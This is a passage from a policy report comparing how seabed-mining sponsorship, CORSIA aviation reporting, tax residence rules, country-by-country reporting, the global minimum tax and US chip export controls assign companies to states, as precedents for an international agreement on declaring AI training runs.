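The Convention requires a second sponsor if nationals of another state party effectively control the applicant, but it does not define effective control. On an economic reading, whoever owns the company, finances it and appoints its managers has effective control. A Canadian parent that owns all of NORI would then have effective control, and Canada, a party to the Convention since 2003, would have to sponsor NORI alongside Nauru. Canada would probably refuse, since it has supported a moratorium on commercial seabed mining since 2023.

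On a regulatory reading, control means a state's legal power over the company. On this reading, Nauru controls NORI because it formed the company, regulates it and can withdraw its sponsorship. The Authority has in practice accepted something close to this. When it approved Tonga Offshore Mining's contract, Tonga was the only sponsor, even though the company was a wholly owned subsidiary of Nautilus Minerals, another Canadian company.

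The regulatory reading is easy to apply because it doesn't require tracing shareholders. But every company is subject to the law of the state that formed it. If that counts as effective control, "another" state could hardly ever have it, and the clause on a second sponsor would have almost no use. The economic reading gives the clause a purpose but requires a test for who controls a listed company. NORI's immediate owner, The Metals Company, is easy to identify, but its large shareholders have included a Swiss offshore contractor, an American investor and a South Korean metals producer.

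The meaning of effective control also determines which areas a company can apply for. The Authority reserves certain areas for developing countries, and a company can apply for one only if developing countries sponsor it and effectively control it. NORI's contract covers reserved areas. On the economic reading, a Canadian-controlled company would not qualify for them, even with Canada as a second sponsor. Delegations negotiating the Authority's future mining rules have argued for both readings, years after the first contracts that depended on the term.

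Even the economic reading leaves a gap when a parent company is in a state that has not joined the treaty. Lockheed Martin's British arm owned UK Seabed Resources, a British company sponsored by Britain, until 2023. The United States is not a state party, so the clause did not require a second sponsor. An AI agreement that required both a subsidiary's state and its parent's state to declare a training run would have the same gap, because only the subsidiary's state would have a duty if the parent's state had not joined.

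### Airlines under CORSIA

International aviation has the most mechanical rule of the three. The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) requires airlines to report their carbon dioxide emissions and, on certain routes, to buy credits for growth above a baseline. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, adopted CORSIA's technical rules in 2018, and monitoring began in 2019. The reporting duty covers operators that emit more than 10,000 tonnes a year on international flights, excluding emissions from small aircraft.

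The rules first assign each flight to an airline, normally by the three-letter code in the flight plan. ICAO issues these codes at the request of a state. The code for British Airways, for example, is "BAW". If the flight plan contains only the aircraft's registration mark, the flight belongs to the airline whose operating certificate lists that aircraft. If no airline's certificate lists it, the flight belongs to the aircraft's owner.

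A second set of tests assigns the airline to a state. Officials apply them in order and stop at the first that gives an answer:

1. If the airline has a three-letter code, it belongs to the state that requested the code.
2. If it has no code but holds an air operator certificate, the safety licence for commercial flying, it belongs to the state that issued the certificate.
3. If it has neither, it belongs to the state where it is registered as a company, or where the operator lives if the operator is a person.

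The tests do not depend on who an airline's shareholders are, where its head office is or where its aircraft fly. EasyJet, for example, operates through British, Austrian and Swiss airlines, each with its own code and each reporting to its own state. A parent airline and its wholly owned subsidiary may combine their reports only if both are registered in the same state and that state agrees.

Each airline has an independent verifier check its figures and sends them to its state by the end of May. The state reviews the figures and passes the data to ICAO by the end of July, including totals for each airline and for traffic between each pair of countries. A small state can ask another to help with the administration, but it must handle enforcement and report to ICAO itself.

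The rule works well for rented equipment. Suppose a British airline hires an aircraft and crew from a Finnish one for the summer. If the flights use the British airline's code, the British airline reports their emissions to Britain, even though the aircraft, pilots and maintenance are Finnish. Cloud computing could work similarly. Each developer would obtain a code from one state, and a data centre would not start a large training run without it. The state that issued the code would declare the run, whoever owned the machines. Unlike a flight plan, a computing job does not already pass through a public authority, so the cloud companies would have to collect and check the codes.

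### Gaps, double declarations and lenient states

CORSIA's tests rarely leave an airline without a state, because almost every operator is registered or resident somewhere. Each state also sends ICAO a list of its airlines, and ICAO publishes the combined list, so other governments can see if an airline is missing or appears twice. Space law has no such list, and UNOOSA may learn only after launch that an operator has no state. The seabed rule ensures that every contractor has a state by making sponsorship a condition of the contract. A sponsor that withdraws must give notice, and the company loses its contract unless it finds another sponsor in time. But The Metals Company's case shows that this works only while companies need a contract from the Authority. A developer can buy chips and electricity without permission from any international body, so a similar condition for training runs would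 depend on states parties denying computers to developers that had no declaring state.

Under the European Union's emissions trading system, an airline without a European licence reports to the member state to which regulators attribute most of its covered emissions. An AI agreement could similarly assign a developer from a non-party state to the state party where it uses the most computing power. This would cover training runs inside the participating countries, but not a run entirely outside them.

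Double declarations are least likely under CORSIA, because only one state reports for each airline. If an airline moves to another state without forming a new company, the new state takes over at the start of the next three-year compliance period, which avoids two reports for the same flights. The Registration Convention also allows only one state of registry, but national registers can still overlap. The UK Space Agency's *UK Supplementary Registry of Space Objects* (2020) lists satellites that Britain licensed but another launching state may have registered. Keeping them separate from Britain's main register reduces the risk of counting them twice. The seabed rule instead adds a second sponsor, because two governments can each supervise part of a group. Both sponsor the same application, so the Authority knows they are answering for one project.

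None of the rules prevents a company from choosing a lenient state. Von der Dunk (2012), in *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?*, warned that private space companies might look for cheap licences as shipowners do. A launching state's liability makes governments more careful about whom they license, but the Dutch interpretation lets an operator's home state avoid that liability. Seabed law relies on equal duties for all sponsors and on the second sponsor, but the regulatory reading of effective control removes most of the protection the second sponsor provides.

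Under CORSIA, an airline gains less by choosing a lenient state. Whether it must offset its emissions depends on the route, so airlines competing between the same two cities face the same rule wherever they are based. A lenient state can still check reports poorly or fail to punish an airline that does not comply. Moving is also difficult because many treaties on air routes let a country refuse an airline from the other country unless that country's nationals own and control it. When the Norwegian Air group set up an Irish airline to fly to the United States, American unions accused it of using a flag of convenience, and the airline had to wait until December 2016 for American approval. AI developers face no comparable restriction. Unless an AI agreement attached conditions to its codes, a developer could form a company in a lenient state, obtain a code there and keep renting the same computers.

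## Tax residence and country-by-country reports, 2013 to 2026

Tax officials decide where companies belong far more often than officials who deal with satellites or airlines do, and much more money depends on their decisions. A country can usually tax a resident company on its worldwide profits, but a foreign company only on what it earns inside the country. Two countries may therefore both claim a profitable company as resident, while the company may prefer to be resident where taxes are low, or nowhere. Since 2013 governments have also set up a system of reports on multinational groups, with fallback rules for when the parent company's state doesn't collect the report or doesn't share it.

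### Tests of residence and the 2017 tie-breaker

The United States determines a company's tax residence by where it was incorporated. A company formed under American law is American for tax purposes wherever its managers work, and a company formed abroad is generally foreign even if it is run from California.

British courts developed a different test, central management and control. The diamond company De Beers was formed in what is now South Africa and had its mines and head office there, but its directors made its most important decisions at meetings in London. In 1906 the House of Lords held that the company was resident in Britain. Ireland and many former British colonies adopted the test, and since 1988 Britain has applied it alongside incorporation.

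Other countries use the place of effective management, where senior people in substance make the key decisions for the business as a whole. This is close to the real seat in company law. It can differ from the place of central management and control if a board meets in one country to approve plans that executives drew up in another.

A company formed in Britain and run from Germany is resident in both countries under their own laws. Two-country tax treaties settle such cases with a tie-breaker. Most of these treaties follow the Model Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Until 2017, Article 4(3) of the model assigned the company to the state where it had its place of effective management. Several countries, including Russia and Thailand, reserved the right to use incorporation instead.

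Under the OECD's *Articles of the Model Convention with respect to Taxes on Income* (2017), when a company is resident in two states, their tax authorities must try to agree on one, taking into account its place of effective management, its place of incorporation and any other relevant factors. If they fail, the company loses the treaty's tax reliefs, except any that the authorities agree to allow.

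Governments made the change because they had come to associate dual residence with tax avoidance and wanted to examine each case. *Dual Residence of Companies under Tax Treaties* (Maisto, Austry and colleagues, 2018) reviews the change critically. One drawback is that a company could apply the old test itself, but now must wait for two governments that have no deadline and no duty to agree.

A deadlock over tax residence costs the company money, so it has a reason to supply the facts and press for a decision. Nobody would lose money if two governments failed to agree on who should declare a training run, so an AI agreement that copied the 2017 text would need a provisional rule, such as requiring both states to declare the run until they agree. It would also need a rule for a company that neither state claims as resident, because the tie-breaker applies only when both do.

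### Apple's Irish subsidiaries

In May 2013, a US Senate subcommittee investigating Apple's taxes reported on Apple Operations International, a holding company that Apple had formed in Ireland in 1980. The company had no employees. Two of its three directors worked for Apple in California, and 32 of its 33 board meetings between 2006 and 2012 took place there. It received about $30 billion in dividends from other Apple companies between 2009 and 2012, but had not filed a corporate income tax return in any country for five years.

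Apple told the subcommittee that the company was not resident anywhere for tax. Irish law at the time generally treated a company as resident only if its central management and control was in Ireland, and this company's was in California. American law based residence on the place of incorporation, which was Ireland. Each country could therefore correctly conclude under its own test that the company was not its resident. The OECD's *Important disclaimer regarding the limitations of the Country-by-Country report statistics* (2023) describes the same mismatch in general terms, and the OECD's reporting form now has a code for "stateless" companies.

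Two other Apple companies formed in Ireland, Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe, were also resident nowhere, but they did business through Irish branches. Ireland could tax the branches' profits, so the dispute over these two companies was about how much profit belonged to the branches. According to the Senate inquiry, Apple Sales International earned about $22 billion in 2011 and paid about $10 million in tax.

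In rulings of 1991 and 2007, the Irish tax authority had approved the companies' method of calculating branch profits. The method left out the profits from using Apple's intellectual property, essentially because the companies' head offices were outside Ireland and managers in the United States made the decisions about that property. In 2016, the European Commission decided that the rulings had given Apple an estimated €13 billion in unlawful state aid from 1991 to 2014. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2020.

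The Court of Justice restored the Commission's decision on 10 September 2024 and gave final judgment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024), a press summary, Irish law required comparing each company's Irish branch with the rest of that company, particularly its head office. The comparison excluded the activities of Apple's American parent because it was a separate company. The Court held that the General Court had wrongly rejected the Commission's finding that the profits belonged to the branches. Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024), a law firm's analysis, puts the amount to be recovered at €14.3 billion. Apple told CNN (2024) that it always paid the taxes it owed and that "there has never been a special deal".

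Ireland could recover the tax because the companies had branches there, even though the judgment did not make them resident in Ireland. A rule based on where work takes place could similarly cover a training run whose developer no state recognises as its own. The same rule would not have covered Apple Operations International, which did almost nothing in Ireland.

Ireland closed the gap for that kind of company by changing its own test. Companies formed there since January 2015 are resident in Ireland unless a tax treaty makes them resident elsewhere, and older companies had until the end of 2020 to adapt. One state's residual rule is enough to close the gap, so Ireland could act without a change in United States law. Companies could still choose their country of residence, however, and Apple moved its holding company's tax residence to Jersey.

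### When a computer server creates a taxable presence

Tax treaties call a taxable branch a permanent establishment. Under Article 5 of the OECD's model tax treaty, this is a fixed place of business through which a company carries on all or part of its work. Since the early 2000s, the OECD's commentary on that article has explained when a computer server counts as one.

A website is software and data, so it has no location and cannot be a place of business. A server is a piece of equipment in a particular building, and can be one. The commentary applies several conditions:

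- The company must have the server at its own disposal, for example by owning or leasing it and operating it.
- The server must stay in one place long enough to count as fixed.
- The work it does must be more than preparatory or auxiliary, such as advertising or relaying information.

A server can be a permanent establishment without anyone working at the site. But a company that pays a provider to host its website normally has no permanent establishment, because the server is at the provider's disposal, even if the company chose the server and its location. Britain disagrees with part of the commentary and holds that a server used to sell goods online cannot by itself be a permanent establishment.

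An American developer that leased chips, installed them in a Norwegian data centre and operated them itself for three years would probably have a taxable presence in Norway. It could argue that training is only preparation for its business, since the commentary gives scientific research as an example of work that may be auxiliary, but that argument would be weak for a company whose main product is the model. If the developer instead rented the same computing power from a cloud company, it would probably have no taxable presence there, although the computation would be identical. A cluster that a cloud company operates but reserves for one customer for years would be harder to classify.

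The server rule would be a poor basis for declaring training runs because developers rent much of their computing power. When they do, the host state would have no taxable branch of the developer to question and would have to start its inquiries with the cloud company. The commentary's distinction between equipment and data is more useful, because an AI agreement could assign a location to the computers while recognising that a copy of the model weights can be anywhere.

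### How country-by-country reporting works

A tax authority can see the accounts of the companies in its own country but may know little about the rest of their group. To help with this, OECD and G20 governments agreed in 2015 that every large multinational should prepare a country-by-country report each year. For each country, the report gives the group's revenue, profit, tax, capital, number of employees and tangible assets. It also lists the group's companies and what they do.

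According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics*, a guide to the data, the duty applies to groups with annual revenue above €750 million, and the parent usually files in its own country. The complete procedure works like this:

1. The group adds up its revenue worldwide for the previous year. If the total is below the threshold, nobody has to file.
2. The ultimate parent files one report for the whole group with the tax authority of the state where it is resident, within 12 months of the end of the year.
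3. That state sends the report to the other states where the group has a company or a permanent establishment, if it has exchange arrangements with them. The usual deadline is 15 months after the end of the year.
4. If the parent's state does not require the report or does not share it, the group can appoint another of its companies as a surrogate parent. The surrogate files the report in its own state, which then shares it.
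5. If there is no surrogate, another state can require the group's company on its territory to file the report there. This is called local filing.

Many states also require each local company in a group to tell the state's tax authority which member will file the group's report, and in which state. The authority then knows whether to expect a report and can tell when one is missing.

According to the accounting firm EY, a state may require local filing only on limited grounds, such as when the parent does not have to file at home. It may also do so when the two states have a general agreement to exchange tax information but no working arrangement for these reports, or when the parent's state has such an arrangement but persistently fails to send them. If the parent must file at home and the two states have no tax information agreement, the standard does not allow local filing, so the other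 state may never see the report.

Chartered Accountants Ireland's *OECD releases Country by Country Reporting guidance* (2020) notes that the standard does not provide for states to exchange locally filed reports automatically. A group may therefore have to file the same report separately in each state that lacks it. Appointing a surrogate parent avoids this repeated filing.

An agreement on declaring training runs could borrow several parts of this procedure. The threshold applies to the whole group, so a company cannot avoid it by dividing its business among subsidiaries, whereas a chemical group can avoid its threshold by dividing production among countries. An AI agreement would need a threshold in FLOP rather than revenue, however, because a new developer can carry out a very large run before it has much revenue. The agreement could also use the order of fallbacks when the state of the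 developer's parent company had not joined. The deadlines would have to be much shorter, since a report that arrives 15 months after the end of the year may describe a model the developer has already replaced.

The list of local companies' notifications would help with the same purpose. A cloud company could tell its government which state a customer had named to declare its training run. If that state later declared nothing, the government would know whom to ask.

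### Filing and exchange figures

Most large groups now fall under the system. IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025) reports that more than 120 countries and territories had laws on country-by-country reporting by 2025, up from 115. The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026) covers reports for 2023, when 109 of the 146 countries and territories in the negotiating group had made filing compulsory. Sixty of them supplied figures on more than 9,400 multinational groups. The United States received 2,098 reports from parent companies resident there, Japan 937, China 836, Germany 547 and Britain 460.

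Some small territories also receive many reports. The OECD figures include 137 filed in the Cayman Islands, more than the 112 filed in Brazil. A rule based on the parent gives such places real administrative work, even if the group's staff and machines are elsewhere. The Cayman Islands can take part in their own right in tax matters, but could not do so under an ordinary treaty between states.

Groups rarely use surrogate parents. The same statistics count 309 surrogate filings in one place and 342 in another, or 3% or 4% of the groups covered. The low number suggests that the main rule works for most groups, but it doesn't show how many reports were missing or how many groups had to file locally.

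Filing a report does not ensure that every interested government receives it. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) counted more than 4,900 exchange relationships between pairs of jurisdictions. According to the tax news site RegFollower (2026), 115 jurisdictions had signed the multilateral agreement to exchange the reports by 29 May 2026.

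The United States exchanges country-by-country reports through bilateral arrangements. It had 53 in operation on 1 July 2026, according to Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Reviews CbC Report Exchange Status with No Changes* (2026). American parent companies file more than a fifth of the reports in the OECD's statistics, so a country without one of these arrangements misses a large part of the information. With an AI registry, each state would only need to send its declarations to one international body, instead of negotiating with every other government.

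### Defects in the reports

Having one company file for the whole group avoids competing reports from several states, but it does not prevent double counting inside the report. The OECD disclaimer describes three ways in which this happens:

- A parent may count dividends from its subsidiaries as profit, although the subsidiaries have already reported the same profit. The OECD told groups in 2019 to exclude these dividends, with effect from financial years starting in 2020.
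- A partnership may report profit as "stateless" while its partners report their shares of the same profit in their own countries.
- If one group company sells goods to another in the same country, which then sells them to a customer, the report counts both sales.

Similar errors could occur with training runs. A cloud subsidiary might list the computation it carried out for a sister company, and the sister company might list it again as its own. Adding the two figures would count the same FLOP twice. Even if each run had a number, the instructions would have to specify which company enters the total.

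The reports also leave out facts that tax authorities would find useful, including the group's ownership structure, its patents and other intangible assets, and individual payments between its companies. Governments differ in how they check and correct the figures before sending them to the OECD. Because some amounts may be counted twice, the OECD warns against using the published totals to calculate effective tax rates.

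Even so, the reports show large differences between where groups employ staff and where they record profits. In the OECD statistics for 2023, 29 "investment hubs", countries and territories with very high foreign investment relative to the size of their economies, accounted for 25% of the profits that groups reported outside their home countries, but 6% of the employees and 15% of the tangible assets. A group can move profits by changing contracts between its companies, and a developer could move the legal ownership of a model in the same way.

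The reports that governments exchange are confidential, but some countries now require public versions. Australia published its first set on 12 November 2026. Its law requires the parent company to report, even if it is foreign, when the group is large enough and has at least A$10 million of Australian turnover. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for tax transparency, says in *Australia Releases First Country-by-Country Tax Reports* (2026) that Apple reported nearly $37 billion of income in Singapore and paid tax there at 9.4%. Almost 90% of Apple's revenue in Singapore came from other Apple companies.

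EU member states have written the bloc's own public reporting rules into national law. The Fair Tax Foundation's *Public country-by-country reporting (pCbCR)* (2026) had examined 741 reports from 650 groups by the end of September 2026. It linked 276 of the groups to filings in Spain and 201 to filings in Romania, with some groups filing in more than one country. Australia and the EU can impose these duties because foreign groups want to do business in their markets. A state with a large market for AI services could require a foreign developer to report its training runs on the same basis, without claiming the developer as one of its own companies.

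### The global minimum tax and its order of claims

The global minimum tax, which more than 135 countries and territories agreed on in 2021, applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% on its profits in a country, one or more governments can charge a top-up. The rules set the order in which governments can claim this top-up, so that they do not collect the same money twice.

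Suppose a group has its ultimate parent in France and a subsidiary in a country that taxes its €100 million profit at 9%. Leaving aside a deduction for local wages and equipment, the top-up is €6 million. The claims come in this order:

1. The subsidiary's own country can collect the €6 million through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it has no such tax, France can collect the money from the parent. If the parent's country had no suitable rule, the claim would pass down the chain of ownership to the country of the next parent company that had one.
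3. If some of the top-up is still uncollected, other countries where the group operates can share it. Half of each country's share depends on the number of employees there and half on the value of tangible assets.

Country-by-country reporting starts with the parent company's state and then turns to others. The minimum tax starts with the country where the profit is, which in an AI agreement would correspond to the host state. Under either order, one state at a time would be responsible, and another would take over if it did nothing.

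The tax gives each state a reason to collect it. If a low-tax country declines to collect the €6 million, France collects it instead and the group saves nothing. Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have introduced domestic top-up taxes, which let them keep such money. Declarations would give states no similar reason to act, because a host state that left another state to declare a training run would lose nothing and save some work.

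The formula for sharing the last part of the tax would not work for declarations either. Two governments can divide €6 million in proportion to employees and equipment, but each would need the whole description of a training run to check the run. The formula might help choose the one state that must file.

The minimum tax has its own information return, filed through a procedure similar to country-by-country reporting. A group can file it centrally in one country, which sends it to the others. Countries that have not received it by 31 December 2026 can require local filing and may impose penalties, according to RegFollower. Thirty-three jurisdictions expected to have working systems for central filing by the end of May 2026. The filing requirement depends less on tax revenue, because a government can fine a local company for a missing report even if the group owes no top-up tax.

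The United States objected to other countries taxing the profits of American groups under these rules, and in January 2026 the negotiating countries agreed to an exception. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, a group with an American ultimate parent can choose to be exempt from the second and third claims. The other governments accepted that the United States had adequate minimum taxes of its own. The exception is open to countries with comparable tax systems, but only the United States qualified at the time of the agreement.

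The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes. If the subsidiary in the example belonged to an American group, the country where it operates could still collect the €6 million, but France and other countries could not collect it if that country did nothing. A state whose developers carry out most of the largest training runs might press for a similar exemption from an AI agreement. If the agreement exempted that state's companies from reporting to other governments, the register could still include some of their foreign runs if host states had a separate duty to declare the clusters on their territory.

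## Export controls that follow headquarters and parents, 2022 to 2026

Tax authorities trace a group's parent to get a report from it, while American export officials do so to keep advanced AI chips away from certain groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that also collects American chemical declarations, began in 2022 with a control based on the chips' destination. By November 2026 its rules also depended on the buyer's headquarters, the buyer's ultimate parent and the customers to whom the buyer rented computing power. These rules are a close precedent for a declaration duty because they deal with the same companies and machines.

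### From destinations to companies

In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips to China. Because the control depended on the destination, a Chinese group could still buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore and install them there. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by requiring a licence for exports to any destination if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5". That group is the American list of countries under arms embargoes, which includes China, Iran and Russia. The rule also added many destinations to the original control, so since then either the destination or the location of the headquarters can trigger the licence requirement.

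Alibaba shows why BIS chose a headquarters test. For chips going to an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia, a test based on location leads to Malaysia, one based on the parent's place of incorporation leads to the Cayman Islands, and only one based on headquarters leads to China. A majority-ownership test would also be unreliable. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, has said that international investors own about 60% of its shares, so such a test could miss it.

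Under the chip rules, the United States looks at whether a company has a foreign parent to decide whether it may receive American goods. It does not claim that these companies are American. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, by contrast, it gave orders to foreign subsidiaries because their parents were American. The chip rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, as the pipeline sanctions covered equipment made that way.

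Exporters can sometimes get a licence for restricted sales. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, set conditions for licensing some chip sales to China itself. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold to customers in the United States, a laboratory must test every shipment, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese headquarters therefore means that the exporter must apply for a licence, and the US government decides whether to grant it.

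### What counts as a headquarters

A company's headquarters could be its registered head office, the place where its board meets, or the place where its senior executives work. The summary of the new controls in BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, uses "headquartered" throughout without specifying which of these applies. It also doesn't explain how to identify an ultimate parent.

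For most large groups, every meaning of "headquarters" points to the same country, but the meanings can diverge when a company is changing countries. Suppose a developer has moved its registered office and chief executive to Singapore, while its board still meets in Hong Kong and most of its engineers remain in Beijing. A chip exporter unsure which country counts can apply for a licence or refuse the sale. If an AI agreement used the same word to assign the duty to declare training runs, Singapore and China could each interpret it to mean that the other had to declare.

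The parent test adds a step because officials must identify the parent before they can look for its headquarters. If a joint venture has no controlling parent, the test would use the venture's own headquarters, and a Chinese group that held half the shares might not count.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS also keeps lists of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. The best known is the Entity List. For years a listing covered only the named company and its branches, because BIS treated a subsidiary as a separate legal person. A listed group could form new subsidiaries faster than officials could add them. By August 2020 BIS had individually listed about 150 companies in the Huawei group.

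BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced that practice with a percentage. From 29 September 2025, a foreign company came under the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. BIS modelled the calculation on one that the US Treasury uses for financial sanctions:

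- The shares of several listed owners are added together, so holdings of 30% and 25% are enough.
- A company that meets the test passes the restrictions on. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the third is covered, although the listed company's economic share in it is only 25%.
- If the owners are under different restrictions, the strictest applies.

An exporter that knew a company had a listed owner but could not find out the size of the owner's stake had to get a licence or rely on an exception. A listed owner with a stake of less than half was a warning sign that called for further checks. The exporter was therefore responsible for tracing the company's owners.

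The table compares the headquarters test with the Affiliates Rule for four companies in Southeast Asia, assuming that every Chinese owner is on a list.

| Company | Headquarters and ultimate-parent test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese group | covered | covered |
| Malaysian company owned half by a Chinese group, half by a Malaysian one | unclear | covered |
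| Singapore company with three Chinese owners of 20% each | probably not covered | covered |
| Singapore company in which a Chinese group has 40% of the shares and most of the votes | probably covered | not covered, but a warning sign |

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. China responded in October 2025 with export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. Those controls also included a 50% test. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their measures for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

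A fixed percentage gives a clearer answer than "headquartered", but it does not always identify a single state. If the Malaysian company in the table had an American group as its other half-owner, a 50% rule would connect it to both China and the United States, and both would have to declare its training runs. If three groups from different countries each owned a third, the rule would connect the company to none of those countries. Neither result is a problem for export officials, who only need to know whether listed owners hold at least half the shares.

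### The guidance of 31 May 2026

For a time it was unclear how much of the headquarters test remained in force. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Some exporters then asked whether the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China had also lapsed.

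BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and so remained in force. The non-enforcement policy covered only destination-based controls, and only for transactions that did not involve a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. Exporters therefore still needed a licence to send chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States, unless an exception applied.

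A Chinese developer that could not buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian company's data centre, sending instructions and receiving results across the border. American law allowed this because BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

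### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS filed the remote-access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In its press release, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The stated aim was to stop groups from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on physical shipments.

The rule does not treat renting computing power as an export. It attaches a condition to the chips instead. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a licence if all of these are true:

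1. The chips will go to a data centre, wherever it is.
2. The data centre will give a customer direct or indirect access to a "significant volume" of computing power.
3. The customer has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or its ultimate parent does.
4. The party sending or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of this, which in American export law includes awareness that it is highly probable.

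BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

The condition still applies after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that installed its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts serving a covered customer above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. A Malaysian company could therefore need American permission to sign a contract in Malaysia with the local subsidiary of a Chinese group.

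Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This inquiry is wider than the licence test. For example, a data centre must find out about a Chinese shareholder with a 10% stake in a Singapore customer, even though that stake does not make the customer Chinese under the headquarters test.

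### The threshold of 12 million

The data centre provides a significant volume of computing power if it gives access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". The regulations define total processing performance (TPP) for a single chip, roughly as the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

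989 × 16 = 15,824

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but its TPP is almost the same. For licence applications, the regulations add up the TPP of every chip, according to the copy on the website CustomsMobile. If the remote-access rule counts the same way, a customer could use 758 H100s without a licence, but the 759th would require one. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the limit.

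TPP measures hardware capacity, not the size of a training run. At 40% of their maximum speed, a plausible rate for training, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A patient developer could therefore carry out a fairly large run without reaching the threshold. But a data centre can check a capacity limit before work starts, without knowing what the customer will train. An AI agreement could use capacity to decide which clusters a host state must report, and FLOP to decide which runs a developer must describe.

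The rule combines "linked data centres" to prevent customers from dividing the work. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 600 H100s in Johor and 600 in Jakarta from one provider that runs the sites as a single system. The total is about 19 million units, so the provider needs a licence. If the developer rents the same numbers from two unconnected providers and trains a separate model at each, neither provider seems to need one. The rule is harder to apply when the developer itself connects the two rented clusters to train one model, because each provider sees only its own half.

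### Ninety days and monthly reports

Data centres that served covered customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS can deny them their next shipment of chips, even where it would struggle to collect a fine.

The rule also returns in part to controlling exports by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. They don't need one if the chips are for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in the United States, as long as certain reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies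 file these reports monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips.

Of the chip rules, this exemption most resembles a declaration duty. Eligibility depends on where the parent is headquartered, and the American government receives regular information about hardware abroad. The parties have a strong reason to report, because otherwise they have to wait for a licence. An AI agreement could similarly offer quicker access to chips to groups whose home state declares their training runs. However, the exemption's reports cover shipments, so they would help a registry locate an American group's clusters but would not describe the models trained there.

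BIS went back to naming countries after three years of tracing parent companies. The change came days after reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore. Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). The company denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, officials checking the buyer's headquarters would have found it in Singapore and raised no objection. Requiring a licence for every shipment to Singapore at least means an official must review each transaction.

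### How Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbours responded

On the day BIS released the rule, a Singapore government spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials and affected companies.

Malaysia had more to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its government still said that data centres must comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Three days before the rule appeared, its trade ministry had announced checks with customs on whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required companies to give it 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips.

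Ang reports that a Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres and that Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Indonesian officials had already raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the request of the FBI, which was trying to trace the company's chips. They reportedly found server racks with no chips.

When Britain and France resisted American orders in 1982, they were protecting signed contracts and factories that could deliver without American help. Southeast Asian data centres, by contrast, need a continuing supply of American chips. BIS has also warned that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, including through import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The fact that Southeast Asian governments cooperate is therefore weak evidence that they accept the parent test as a matter of law. It does suggest that host states will help check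 on foreign customers if their own supply of chips depends on it.

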